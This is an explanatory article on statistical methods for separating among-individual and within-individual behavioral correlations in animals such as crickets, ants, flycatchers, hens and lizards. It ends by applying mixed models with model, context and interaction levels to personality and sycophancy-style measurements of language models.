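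Estimating a separate correlation for each individual takes many tests. If a bird's true correlation were zero, an estimate from five tests would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time. With 30 tests, the standard error would still be about 0.19. The Etosha elephants had an average of 107 weekly records each, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.10 if the weeks were independent. With fewer data, researchers can still estimate separate residual matrices for a few groups, such as males and females.

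### States and places that last as long as the study

The opposite error is to count a temporary or external influence as a lasting difference between individuals, as in the earlier example of the week-long food shortage. The same error can occur when an animal stays in one location throughout the study. Some ecologists call the resulting repeatability *pseudo-repeatability*.

Niemelä and Dingemanse (2017), in *Individual versus pseudo-repeatability in behaviour*, measured this effect in wild field crickets. They repeatedly recorded flight initiation distance, which is how near a threat comes before an animal flees. They moved some adults between burrows, tested others at burrows the crickets chose, and kept a third group at one burrow. The table shows how much of the variation was due to the cricket and how much to the burrow.

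| Adult crickets | Individual | Burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by the researchers | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Moving naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| Kept at one burrow | 31.1% | Included in the individual share |

In the first two groups, the individual and burrow shares add up to 26.5% and 27.5%. The 31.1% for the stationary crickets is roughly what we would expect if the individual share included the effect of the burrow. Moving the crickets did not detectably change the average or variance of their behavior, so handling is unlikely to explain the difference.

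The same error can make unrelated behaviors look like a syndrome. Suppose the variance in a second behavior divides in the same way as the variance in flight initiation distance does in the naturally moving crickets, and that the individual deviations in the two behaviors are unrelated but the burrow effects have a correlation of 0.8. If the crickets never changed burrows, r_ind would appear to be about 0.30 rather than zero. Better data on the same crickets at the same burrows would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

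Wilson disputes whether such results are biased. The stationary crickets did differ consistently, and a repeatability that includes the burrow is correct for animals that stay where they are. In a territorial species, heritable differences may determine which animals win the best territories, so controlling for territory would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Wilson prefers to treat the estimates with and without location as answers to different questions. This is a fair point about terminology, but the choice affects what the estimate can predict. An r_ind that includes location can predict how a bird will behave on its present territory, but the prediction may fail once the bird moves, and such an r_ind poorly predicts which tendencies the bird's offspring will inherit.

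Because states fade, longer intervals between tests help to detect slow ones. The table below shows results for an invented bird population tested twice, for several different intervals between the tests. Lasting differences among birds account for a quarter of the variance in each behavior, with a true r_ind of 0.4. A slow state accounts for another quarter, and its effects on the two behaviors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between a bird's state at the first test and its state at the second falls by a factor of e for every 30 days between them.

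| Interval between sessions | Apparent repeatability | Apparent r_ind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 1 week | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 30 days | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 90 days | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Comparing only the first two rows could make the estimates look stable, because a week is short compared with how long the state lasts. The intervals have to extend well beyond the duration of the suspected state. Bell and her coauthors found lower repeatability over intervals longer than a year, which fits this pattern but could also arise if the animals' usual behavior changed as they aged.

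Researchers can estimate the slow part directly by testing each bird several times a season over several seasons. Adding the term `(1 | s | bird:season)` to the brms model gives every bird a separate deviation for each season. The raw covariance then has three parts: one that lasts across seasons, one that lasts for a single season and one that changes between tests. A long food shortage will mostly affect the seasonal part rather than r_ind.

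If an animal never changes location, even a long series of tests cannot separate the effect of the individual from the effect of its location. Juvenile field crickets do not switch burrows on their own, but Niemelä and Dingemanse moved them between burrows and could then attribute 10.0% of the variation to the individual and 6.0% to the burrow.

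## What animal studies found when they separated the levels

Researchers who separated the two levels in animals got very different results, sometimes for different pairs of behaviors in the same animals. The table below gives examples from five species. Maák, Trigos-Peral and colleagues tested workers of the ant *Myrmica rubra* from 23 colonies near Kraków, Poland (*Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences*, 2020). Montalcini, Petelle and Toscano tracked hens in a Swiss barn for eight months (*Commercial laying hens exhibit long-term consistent individual differences and behavioural syndromes*, 2023). Martorell-Barceló, Signaroli and colleagues tested pearly razorfish, small Mediterranean fish that bury themselves in sand (*Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish*, 2023). The other rows cover the collared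 flycatchers and common lizards mentioned earlier.

| Animals | Behaviors | Number | Tests each | r_P | r_ind (95% interval) | r_e (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Activity and meandering | 227 | 3 | −0.74* | −0.89 (−0.92 to −0.82) | −0.60 (−0.68 to −0.56) |
| Ants | Activity and exploration | 227 | 3 | 0.42* | 0.91 (0.72 to 0.97) | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| Ants | Activity and aggression | 227 | 3 | 0.11* | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.02) |
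| Hens | Vertical movement and going outdoors | 194 | About 26 | – | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.61) | – |
| Razorfish | Exploration and activity | 39–44 | About 3 | – | 0.65 (0.22 to 0.94) | – |
| Flycatchers | Aggression and risk-taking | 307 | 1, or 2–6 for the split | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.42) | Strongest of three pairs (plotted only) | Plotted only |
| Lizards, pregnant females | Hiding time and immobility | Up to 83 | 3 | – | Positive (plotted only) | – |

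Asterisks mark raw correlations derived from the published correlations and repeatabilities, including the part due to differences between colonies. A dash means the study's main results give no value.

### Ants and great tits

Maák and colleagues tested each ant on three consecutive days. They filmed it walking in a dish for three minutes and calculated the distance it covered (activity) and how much it turned per centimeter (meandering). In another test, they let it out of a tube into an unfamiliar box and counted the squares it entered. To measure aggression, they presented it with a dead ant from another colony and scored its response from 0 for fleeing to 3 for biting or stinging.

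Activity and meandering were negatively correlated at both levels. Ants that walked farther than others turned less per centimeter, and so did each ant when it walked farther than usual. However, both scores come from the same film, and meandering is calculated by dividing the amount of turning by distance. A brief burst of speed could therefore raise the activity score and lower the meandering score even if the two behaviors were otherwise unrelated.

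Maák and colleagues measured activity and exploration in separate tests, run in random order with an hour's break between them. More active ants also explored more, but an ant did not explore more on days when it was more active than usual. The raw correlation would be 0.42, less than half of r_ind. Differences among workers in the same colony contribute about 0.24 of this, differences between colonies 0.17, and the residual 0.01. The lasting differences only had to persist for three days, so an ant that was unwell throughout could have contributed to them.

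The raw correlation between activity and aggression would be about 0.11, too low to be statistically significant with 227 ants tested once each. Repeated testing showed a clear among-individual correlation (r_ind) of 0.35. Whether more active colonies are also more aggressive is still uncertain, because the correlation between colonies was 0.15, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.56.

Moiron Cacharron (2018), in *Adaptive causes of among-individual differences in behaviour from theory to data*, found a similar pattern in great tits making decisions in a laboratory experiment. Birds that decided faster on average also made more mistakes on average. She found no such trade-off within individuals or in the raw data. If r_e was close to zero, variation from one decision to the next diluted the trade-off in the raw data rather than masking it. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which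 each person makes more mistakes when writing faster than usual.

### Collared flycatchers over eight years

*Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* (2015) provides the most detailed evidence on how correlations change over time. Garamszegi and six colleagues tested male collared flycatchers at nest boxes near Budapest in every breeding season from 2007 to 2015 except 2008, which they left out because they had too few birds.

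The researchers first placed a caged female on a male's nest box and timed how long he took to land at the entrance. They then attached a sheet of paper with colored drawings to the box and timed him again. The difference between the two times measured novelty avoidance. To measure aggression, they presented a caged male and timed the first attack. Finally, an observer walked toward the bird while he was confronting this rival or sitting nearby. The distance at which he left and did not return measured risk-taking.

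Garamszegi and colleagues calculated the raw correlations for each year and combined them in a meta-analysis that treated each year as a study. In the table below, a positive correlation means that males bolder in one test were also bolder in the other.

| Behaviors | Males | Average r_P (95% interval) | Differences between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty avoidance and aggression | 264 | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.36) | Positive in some years, negative in others |
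| Novelty avoidance and risk-taking | 255 | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.28) | None detected |
| Aggression and risk-taking | 307 | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.42) | None detected |

For novelty avoidance and aggression, real differences between years explained an estimated 56% or so of the variation in the yearly correlations, and chance explained the rest. A researcher who visited only in 2011 would have found a significant negative correlation and might have concluded that males that ignored the paper were slower to attack, though most other years would have suggested the opposite.

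In five of the seasons, Garamszegi and colleagues retested some of the males, which let them separate the levels. They had 16 to 28 males a year, tested an average of 2.7 times each. Aggression and risk-taking had the strongest and most consistent among-individual correlation. The within-individual correlations did not differ detectably between the three pairs of behaviors, but the one between novelty avoidance and aggression varied most from year to year.

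The raw correlation was negative in 2011, when repeatability was only 0.05 for novelty avoidance and 0.04 for aggression. With repeatabilities that low, even a perfect among-individual correlation could have contributed only about 0.04 to the raw correlation, so almost all of the negative correlation must have come from changes within males. Garamszegi and colleagues did find a strong within-individual component that year.

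The link between aggression and risk-taking is the best candidate for a syndrome, but it cannot be entirely due to lasting differences among males either. Weighted by the number of males, repeatability within a season averaged about 0.16 for aggression and 0.39 for risk-taking. Even an r_ind of 1 would contribute only about 0.25 to the raw correlation of 0.32, so the rest would have to come from r_e. This calculation is approximate because the raw correlations include males tested only once.

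The order of the tests may have strengthened this link. The observer often approached while the male was attacking the caged rival. Garamszegi and colleagues waited until each male had left and returned at least once, to make sure that he had noticed the observer. This rules out simple distraction, but a male that was eager to fight may still have accepted more risk to continue. In 2012, Garamszegi and Herczeg had warned that one test could affect the next.

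The yearly estimates of r_ind are also very uncertain. With 20 males, 2.7 tests each and a repeatability of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.6. Garamszegi and colleagues considered their estimates reliable because the raw correlations calculated from them agreed fairly well with those in the full sample (r = 0.76). But this check is weak, because a model that assigned too much covariance to individuals and too little to the residual would give the same total. The repeated tests also left out the shyest males, because the researchers could retest only males they had caught, and shy males were harder to catch.

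It is also unclear whether the syndrome lasts longer than one season. Among the 19 to 21 males tested in more than one year, repeatability between years was 0.02 for novelty avoidance, 0.06 for aggression and 0.12 for risk-taking. Garamszegi and colleagues suggest that repeatability for risk-taking differs from zero because its interval starts at 0.009, but their model allows only positive variances, so the interval could not have included zero. With repeatability this low, the link between the behaviors may partly reflect each male's state that season.

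To explain the changes between years, they tested whether the raw correlation between novelty avoidance and aggression varied with temperature, nest predation, competition for nest boxes and the proportion of young males. The correlation tended to be more positive in years with a higher proportion of young males. Competition was related to the correlation only when the model also included age and temperature. They described this analysis as exploratory, which is appropriate for four explanations and eight years of data. Fewer than 15% of adult males return, so the correlation may have changed because different males were present, even if no male changed his behavior.

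### Syndromes that last and syndromes that disappear

Montalcini and colleagues followed hens long enough to rule out many temporary states. A tag on each hen recorded which level of the barn she was on. Hens that moved up and down more also went outdoors on more days (r_ind = 0.50) and responded more strongly when fresh feed arrived (r_ind = 0.47, interval 0.35 to 0.59). To avoid a built-in correlation, the researchers excluded time outdoors when calculating how much each hen moved.

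The hens also differed consistently in when they used the nest boxes (repeatability = 0.52), but this timing was not detectably correlated with any of the other behaviors. Hens that moved more apparently slept on the top level less often (r_ind = −0.23), contrary to the researchers' prediction. The direction of this correlation needs checking, because the paper defines the variable once as sleeping on the top level and once as sleeping on a lower one.

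Montalcini and colleagues do not report r_e. By default, their software would not have estimated it for this combination of normal, skewed and yes-or-no variables, so some of the within-individual covariance may have ended up in r_ind. With 26 days per hen, this would change r_ind by at most about a tenth of r_e. A lasting external cause is harder to rule out. Montalcini and colleagues accounted for body mass and bone fractures, but suggest that a hen's dominance rank might determine where she spends her time.

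Martorell-Barceló and colleagues put each razorfish in an aquarium with sand and tested it on up to four consecutive days. More exploratory fish were also more active, and both traits were associated with coming out of the sand sooner after a simulated attack. The correlation between exploration and the time taken to emerge was −0.94, with an interval from −0.98 to −0.75. These correlations are probably so strong partly because all three scores depend on a fish's willingness to leave the sand. Time spent outside the sand counted toward both exploration and activity, and boldness was measured as the time a fish took to come out.

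Their result on daily rhythms is more informative about separate behaviors. After the laboratory tests, they released the fish with transmitters and recorded when each one became active and went to rest. More aggressive fish did both later. They had measured aggression before release, so a state that lasted only a day or two could not have caused this link. However, the analysis included only 29 fish. It also treated each fish's predicted daily rhythm as an exact measurement, so it understates the uncertainty, as other analyses of BLUPs do.

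Wu and colleagues found a syndrome in common lizards that apparently lasted only as long as pregnancy. Pregnant females that hid longer than others after a simulated attack also needed more taps with a brush before they ran, and ran a shorter distance. After the females gave birth, the researchers could no longer detect these correlations. They had expected pregnancy to weaken or reverse the syndrome.

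The researchers attribute the syndrome to the burden of carrying young. But their model for pregnant females already included litter weight relative to body size, so differences in that weight probably don't fully explain the syndrome. Pregnancy may instead make other differences between females, such as strength, matter more.

The evidence that the syndrome disappeared is strongest for hiding time and immobility, whose correlation was clearly stronger before birth than after. The evidence from males is much weaker. Wu and colleagues found no correlation in 24 males, but with so few animals and a typical repeatability of 0.37, the standard error would be about 0.33. They also found none in 246 newborn lizards tested twice each, where the standard error would be about 0.13, so a strong syndrome in newborns is unlikely if their behavior was about as repeatable as that of most animals.

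In *You eat what you are*, Vallon, Grom and colleagues (2016) looked for a harmful effect like the one proposed for fishing spiders. They studied common gobies, small fish whose males guard their eggs but often eat some of them. They tested 23 males repeatedly, with and without eggs, and found that more active males ate more eggs. The number of eggs a male ate was unrelated to how vigorously he fanned them.

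In a separate experiment, Vallon and colleagues measured males' activity twice a day for a week before giving them eggs, and compared the 32 most active males with the 32 least active. Because they measured activity beforehand, temporary changes while a male was guarding eggs could not determine which group he was in. They report that the link between activity and egg eating was strong early in the breeding season but disappeared later. A male's usual activity may therefore help predict how many eggs he eats, but only for part of the season.

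### When the within-individual correlation is the main result

Sometimes lasting differences among individuals contribute little to a behavioral correlation, as in the mosquitofish and medaka described earlier. Garamszegi and colleagues cite two other studies in which changes within individuals were important. In 2014, Brommer and colleagues concluded that residual correlations, rather than properties of individuals, explained an apparent boldness syndrome in nest defense. In 2015, Dosmann, Brooks and Mateo used within-individual correlations to link a behavioral syndrome in wild Belding's ground squirrels to body condition and the stress hormone cortisol.

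A within-individual correlation is particularly useful for a question like the one about squirrels. If squirrels with high cortisol are less active than others, something early in life could have caused both. If each squirrel is less active when its own cortisol is higher than usual, early life can't explain the correlation, because it doesn't change between tests. The correlation still does not show whether cortisol changes activity, activity changes cortisol, or something else, such as food, changes both.

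Opposite signs at the two levels are harder to establish because researchers must estimate both correlations well. Careau and colleagues give two examples from performance studies: the white-footed mice and the athletes described earlier.

### How researchers usually analyze and interpret their data

Most studies of behavior and physical performance cannot distinguish these cases. In a 2025 review, Careau and colleagues collected studies that reported an association between behavior and locomotor performance, such as sprint speed or endurance, in many kinds of animals. The vast majority reported raw correlations, and only a handful examined genetic correlations or the effects of selective breeding.

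Raw correlations are especially hard to interpret here because performance tests depend on motivation. A frightened lizard may run faster down a track and hide for longer afterward, which would contribute to r_e. But Careau and colleagues point out that some animals may be consistently more willing to exert themselves than others, even when a researcher chases them. Motivation can also contribute to r_ind, so separating the levels does not by itself separate motivation from physical ability.

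Researchers also disagree about what repeatability means. In *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä examined 88 articles from 2015 to 2019 that estimated it. Of the 84 with a clear interpretation, 59 interpreted repeatability as both differences among individuals and flexibility within them, 21 as flexibility only, and four as differences among individuals only.

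The figure of 59 depends partly on how the reviewers classified the phrase "consistent individual differences", which they counted as referring to both levels. They report similar conclusions when they counted it as referring only to differences among individuals. In a survey of 430 researchers, they found somewhat better understanding. About 43% described repeatability as the relative amount of difference in individuals' averages, while 38% chose an answer that included flexibility.

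This confusion matters when researchers compare groups. Repeatability can be higher in one group because its members differ more from one another or because each member varies less. Only a third of the researchers surveyed recognized that repeatability alone cannot distinguish these causes. In the common lizards, for example, females varied more than males from test to test in all three behaviors, but repeatability differed clearly between the sexes only for escape distance. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both among-individual and within-individual variance, but only 27 of the 88 articles did so.

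Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues write that researchers often fail to test theories about personality at the among-individual level, but they did not count how often. Their figures cover how researchers interpret repeatability, and the review of performance covers only one area of research, so neither gives an overall rate at which studies of behavior use raw correlations where they need r_ind.

### What the correlations mean for evolution

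Dochtermann and Dingemanse reported an average autonomy of 0.67, which means a loss of about a third in the potential response to selection. That loss is a reason to care about syndromes. Most of their genetic matrices covered only two to four behaviors, and four of the 15 studies were of three-spined sticklebacks.

For two behaviors with equal genetic variance and a genetic correlation of r_A, average autonomy over all directions of selection is

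autonomy = √(1 − r_A²)

A genetic correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces autonomy by only about 5%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about 13%. An autonomy of 0.67 corresponds to a genetic correlation of about 0.7, positive or negative.

Chance errors in a small study can look like a constraint, so Dochtermann and Dingemanse corrected for them. For each matrix, they simulated 1,000 datasets of the same size with no genetic correlations, then divided the observed autonomy by the average autonomy in the simulations. In one stickleback population, the correction raised autonomy from 0.455 to 0.485. They also excluded seven matrices with estimated correlations at or beyond ±1. Those estimates were unreliable, but excluding them may have removed some very strong genetic correlations.

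They suggest that behavioral correlations may constrain evolution more than correlations between other traits do. The loss was 33% for behavior, 13% for body measurements and 18% for life-history traits such as growth and fertility. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they averaged the autonomies of separate matrices for behavior but converted an average correlation into a single autonomy for the other traits. The second method can give a higher autonomy for the same set of traits. Suppose half of all pairs of traits have a genetic correlation of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average correlation is 0.5, which converts to an autonomy of 0.87, while averaging the autonomies of the pairs gives 0.72.

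The meta-analysis does not show how strongly a particular r_ind constrains evolution, because r_ind also includes the lasting effects of the environment. Suppose that additive genetic effects account for 52% of the lasting differences in each behavior, the average that Dochtermann and colleagues found in 2015, and permanent environmental effects for the rest. Then

r_ind = 0.52·r_A + 0.48·r_PE

An r_ind of 0.5 could come from a genetic correlation of 0.04 and a permanent environmental correlation of 1, which would put almost no constraint on the two behaviors evolving independently. It could also come from a genetic correlation of 1 and a permanent environmental correlation of −0.04, in which case selection could not change one behavior without changing the other.

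Even a strong genetic correlation slows evolution only in some directions. If selection favors birds that are both more aggressive and more exploratory, a positive genetic correlation speeds up the response. The correlation can also change. Dochtermann and Dingemanse point out that past selection for certain combinations of behaviors can create a genetic correlation by making separate genes occur together. Such a correlation would weaken quickly once selection stopped favoring those combinations.

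## Applying the separation to language models

Researchers can give two language models exactly the same instructions, whereas they cannot make two great tits equally hungry. They can therefore include in the study design conditions that an ecologist often has to leave in the residual, and the statistical model needs two more levels.

The individual here is a model, meaning one fixed set of *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A researcher could instead treat a persona, or a product that combines a model with particular instructions, as the individual. The *context* is the *system prompt* (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), persona or earlier conversation in which the researcher measures the model's behavior.

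Suppose a researcher measures how favorably a model comments on a user's mediocre essay (praise) and how often it withdraws a correct answer after the user objects (yielding). One system prompt tells the model to act as an encouraging coach, and another as a strict examiner. The coaching prompt may increase both praise and yielding, much as hunger increased both aggression and exploration in the birds. But the researcher knows which prompt each model received and can give every model the same prompts. When every model appears in every context, statisticians call model and context *crossed* factors.

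Testing models also avoids most of the timing problems that Garamszegi and Herczeg raised. The weights stay the same between conversations, so a researcher can measure praise today and yielding next month, and one test cannot affect the next unless both are in the same conversation. Timing can still matter if a product stores memories of earlier conversations or a provider changes the model without notice. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore recommends recording the exact model version and the date of every query.

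### A model with four levels

For model j in context k, the praise score in sample s is

x_jks = μ_x + m_xj + c_xk + d_xjk + e_xjks

and yielding, y, has an equation of the same form. The model effect, m, is how far a model's average over all contexts lies above or below that of other models. The context effect, c, is how much a context raises or lowers the score in models generally. The interaction, d, is how much more or less a context affects this model than it affects models generally. The last term, e, is the chance difference between samples. Language models usually pick each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

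In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) fitted this statistical model to one trait at a time. Ten language models rated each word five times on scales such as morality, and the words served as contexts. With two traits, each of the four terms has its own 2×2 covariance matrix and therefore its own correlation between the traits.

| Level | A positive correlation means that |
|---|---|
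| Model (r_ind) | models that praise more than others on average also yield more on average |
| Context (r_con) | contexts that increase praise in models generally also increase yielding |
| Model-by-context (r_int) | if a context increases praise unusually strongly in one model, it also increases yielding unusually strongly in that model |
| Repeated sample (r_sam) | when one model responds repeatedly in one context, the conversations with more praise also have more yielding |

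Only r_ind describes a behavioral syndrome among models. A high r_con mainly reflects the contexts and could occur even if all models were identical. The interaction resembles the random slopes in the section on temperature, where birds differed in how strongly they responded to warmth. The sample correlation, r_sam, is zero unless the researcher takes both scores from the same conversation, because otherwise nothing links their chance deviations.

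Interactions between model and context can be large. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they changed models' outputs when added to a prompt. The rankings were almost uncorrelated between models from different families (0.12 for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, −0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3). A statistical model with only separate effects for model and context would miss such differences. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier analysis of multilingual benchmarks for this limitation, which kept it from showing whether particular models did unusually well in particular languages.

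### A worked example

As before, the covariances add up. If M, C, D and E are the shares of variance due to models, contexts, the interaction and repeated samples, the raw correlation is

r_P = r_ind·√(M_x·M_y) + r_con·√(C_x·C_y) + r_int·√(D_x·D_y) + r_sam·√(E_x·E_y)

In this invented case, both behaviors have the same shares:

| Level | Share of variance | Correlation | Contribution to r_P |
|---|---|---|---|
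| Model | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Context | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Model-by-context | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Repeated sample | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.36 |

A researcher who pools scores from many models and contexts will find a correlation of 0.36, of which models' lasting differences contribute only 0.02.

If the researcher studies a single model across many contexts, the model effect is constant and drops out. The remaining covariance is 0.28 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.34 and the remaining variance is 0.80, so the correlation is 0.34/0.80, or about 0.43. This correctly describes how the two behaviors change together in a typical model, but it does not show whether models that praise more than others also yield more. The correlation among models is 0.1, and the within-model correlation would still be 0.43 if the correlation among models were −0.5.

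Comparing many models in one context has the opposite effect because the context effect is constant. The correlation is then (0.02 + 0.06)/0.60, or 0.13. This is close to r_ind only because the interaction contributes little covariance here. Data from a single context cannot show whether a model praises a lot in general or only in that context.

The variance shares also depend on which contexts the researcher chooses. Researchers don't control how much hunger varies among wild birds, but they do decide how extreme a language model's system prompts are. If more extreme prompts doubled the context effects and changed nothing else, the pooled correlation would rise from 0.36 to 0.55, while the among-model correlation would stay at 0.1. Pooled correlations are therefore hard to compare between studies, even studies of the same models.

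### Why the models need the same contexts

A model's average praise over all the contexts in which the researcher tests it is

x̄_j = μ_x + m_xj + c̄_x + d̄_xj + ē_xj

where a bar means an average over contexts and samples. If every model has the same contexts, c̄_x is the same number for every model. It raises or lowers all the averages equally, so it cancels when the researcher compares models. The coaching prompt might double everyone's praise score, but it cannot make one model look more flattering than another unless the models respond to it differently.

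If the models are given different contexts, c̄_x differs between them. A model that received more coaching prompts would score higher on both praise and yielding, which would look like a lasting difference between models. The table below shows the correlation between model averages in the invented case, with one sample per context.

| Contexts per model | Same contexts for every model | Different random contexts for each model |
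|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Ten contexts are enough to bring the correlation close to 0.1 if they are shared, but if they are not, the correlation is still 50% too large even with 20.

The worst case is a comparison of commercial products, each with its own developer's system prompt, because each model always occurs with the same prompt and no analysis can separate their effects. Refusals are a smaller problem. If a few models refuse in a few contexts, the mixed model can estimate the effects of those contexts from the other models and adjust for them. But if models refuse mainly in contexts where they would have scored unusually high or low, the adjustment will be wrong.

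Even when the language models share contexts, the two-level model that ecologists use misestimates r_ind. It treats context effects as residual variation and subtracts the portion expected to remain in each language model's average, although shared effects already cancel when the language models are compared. With ten shared contexts and one sample in each, the two-level model would estimate r_ind at about −0.05 instead of 0.1. Adding context as a level corrects the error.

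### Which level Serapio-García and colleagues measured

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The main questionnaire had 300 statements and a second had 44. Both measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

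To obtain varied scores from each model, the researchers combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 prompted profiles per model. One self-description mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, and another mentions depression and rarely going out. The researchers put each statement in a separate prompt and recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of having it write one.

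They then calculated correlations across the 1,250 profiles separately for each model. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. This correlation was close to zero in models without *instruction tuning*, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

These are correlations within one model across contexts, so they combine the context effects with that model's interactions and exclude differences between models. They also contain no sampling noise, because the researchers did not sample the answers. In the worked example, removing the noise would raise the single-model correlation from 0.43 to 0.57 (0.34/0.60), even further from the among-model correlation of 0.1.

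This is a sensible level to study for the researchers' main purpose, which was to find out whether questionnaires consistently measure the personality that a model simulates. A correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that scores on two questionnaires depend on the same features of a prompt. It does not show that models that score higher on extraversion in one questionnaire also score higher in the other.

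The same applies to Serapio-García and colleagues' test of behavior. They told the largest model in each family to be anything from "extremely" low to "extremely" high in a trait and had it write social media posts. Questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the personality that software inferred from the posts, which they compare favorably with 0.38 in humans. But the human figure comes from differences between people who had not been told what personality to show, while the figure for models shows that the questionnaire answers and the posts both followed the prompt. The two correlations describe different levels, so the higher one does not mean that questionnaires predict behavior better in models than in people.

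The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250. If the self-descriptions cause most of the variation, there are only about 50 independent profiles, and two of those describe a widowed photographer in nearly the same sentences, rearranged. A correlation of 0.4 between different traits would then have a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.02. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the personas with different instructions does not produce the random variation between individuals that a factor analysis needs. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues more broadly that personas simulated by one model are not independent, and that results from them generalize only to that model and to similar prompts.

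Their public data could still provide an estimate of r_ind. All 18 models received the same profiles, so the context effects would cancel from the model averages. However, six models had no instruction tuning and gave mostly unreliable answers, and the other twelve came from only four developers. Instruction tuning also raised extraversion and agreeableness together in some families, so a reanalysis of all 18 models would have to include training stage as a fixed effect, just as the elephant analysis had to include sex.

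*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design. It put the questionnaire answers of 272 people into system prompts, one person at a time, and had each of 14 models predict that person's answers to other questionnaires. The correlation across personas within a model is the right one to use here, because the study tests whether the model has learned which traits correlate in people.

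*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports one analysis with random intercepts for model, temperature and prompt, which tested whether trait scores changed with training. For the relationship between self-regulation and the Big Five, it instead reports linear regressions for each training phase. If these regressions pool scores from different models and prompts, their coefficients mix among-individual and within-individual relationships, as the 0.36 in the worked example does.

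### Few models, and many of them related

The number of models limits the precision of r_ind, however many contexts and samples the researcher adds. Even with perfect measurements of ten unrelated models, an estimate of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.69. With 40 models, it would be −0.22 to 0.40. A study needs about 29 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) gives this need for many respondents as one reason why researchers had rarely applied psychometric methods to benchmarks. A developer who tests only a single custom model cannot estimate r_ind.

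Many of the available language models are related to each other. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) analyzes 143 models that descend from the same version of Qwen 2.5 7B, through further training or by merging the weights of several models. Adding all of them to a sample would be like studying a syndrome in 143 birds from one family. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and finds that they form six separate groups, each descended from one model trained from scratch.

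Models with separate weights can also be related, because developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (*distillation*). *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that the new model retains recognizable traces of the old one and warns that two models may agree because they inherited the same tendencies.

Language models are related to different degrees. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures how much models overlap in the tokens they favor, after correcting for shared vocabulary. The average overlap was 0.35 for models trained on identical data, 0.33 for a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.25 for successive generations and 0.17 for unrelated models. In the study of prompt adjectives, o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, were the only pair with clearly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.44.

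Treating related models as independent makes false positives more likely. Suppose a researcher tests 30 models, three from each of ten families, and family accounts for 80% of the lasting differences among models in each behavior. If the behaviors are unrelated, the 30 models provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. A test that assumes all 30 are independent would find a significant correlation about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

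The simplest remedy is to add family as a level, as with the ant colonies. A more detailed one is to account for how closely the models are related, as geneticists do with animals when they estimate genetic correlations. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, calculated the similarity between models from how they continue short passages of text. The family trees they reconstructed for 111 open and 45 closed models mostly matched the known relationships. They suggest using 128 passages with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model.

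A researcher could enter these similarities into the mixed model as the expected correlations between the effects of different language models. The passages should be unrelated to the behaviors under study, because otherwise the analysis would partly use those behaviors to correct the data on them.

### Shared scoring and temperature zero

Taking both scores from a single response can create a correlation, and so can having one *judge model* (a language model that rates other models' responses) score both behaviors. When both scores come from one response, its chance features affect both, which contributes to r_sam. With more samples, the effect of these chance features on the model averages becomes negligible.

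A judge's consistent errors are more serious because they don't average out. Suppose the judge scores longer responses higher on both praise and yielding, and some models always write longer responses. If length accounts for a third of the variation between models in each score, r_ind will appear to be 0.33 even when the two behaviors are unrelated.

As with human observers, the researcher can compare the scores of two judge models. The judges should come from different lineages, because two models trained on the same outputs may well make the same mistakes.

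The *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeating a prompt gives nearly the same response each time. This removes what can be a large source of variation. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that when models wrote repeatedly as the same personas, chance accounted for about half of the variation in language in the most consistent model and over 80% in the least consistent.

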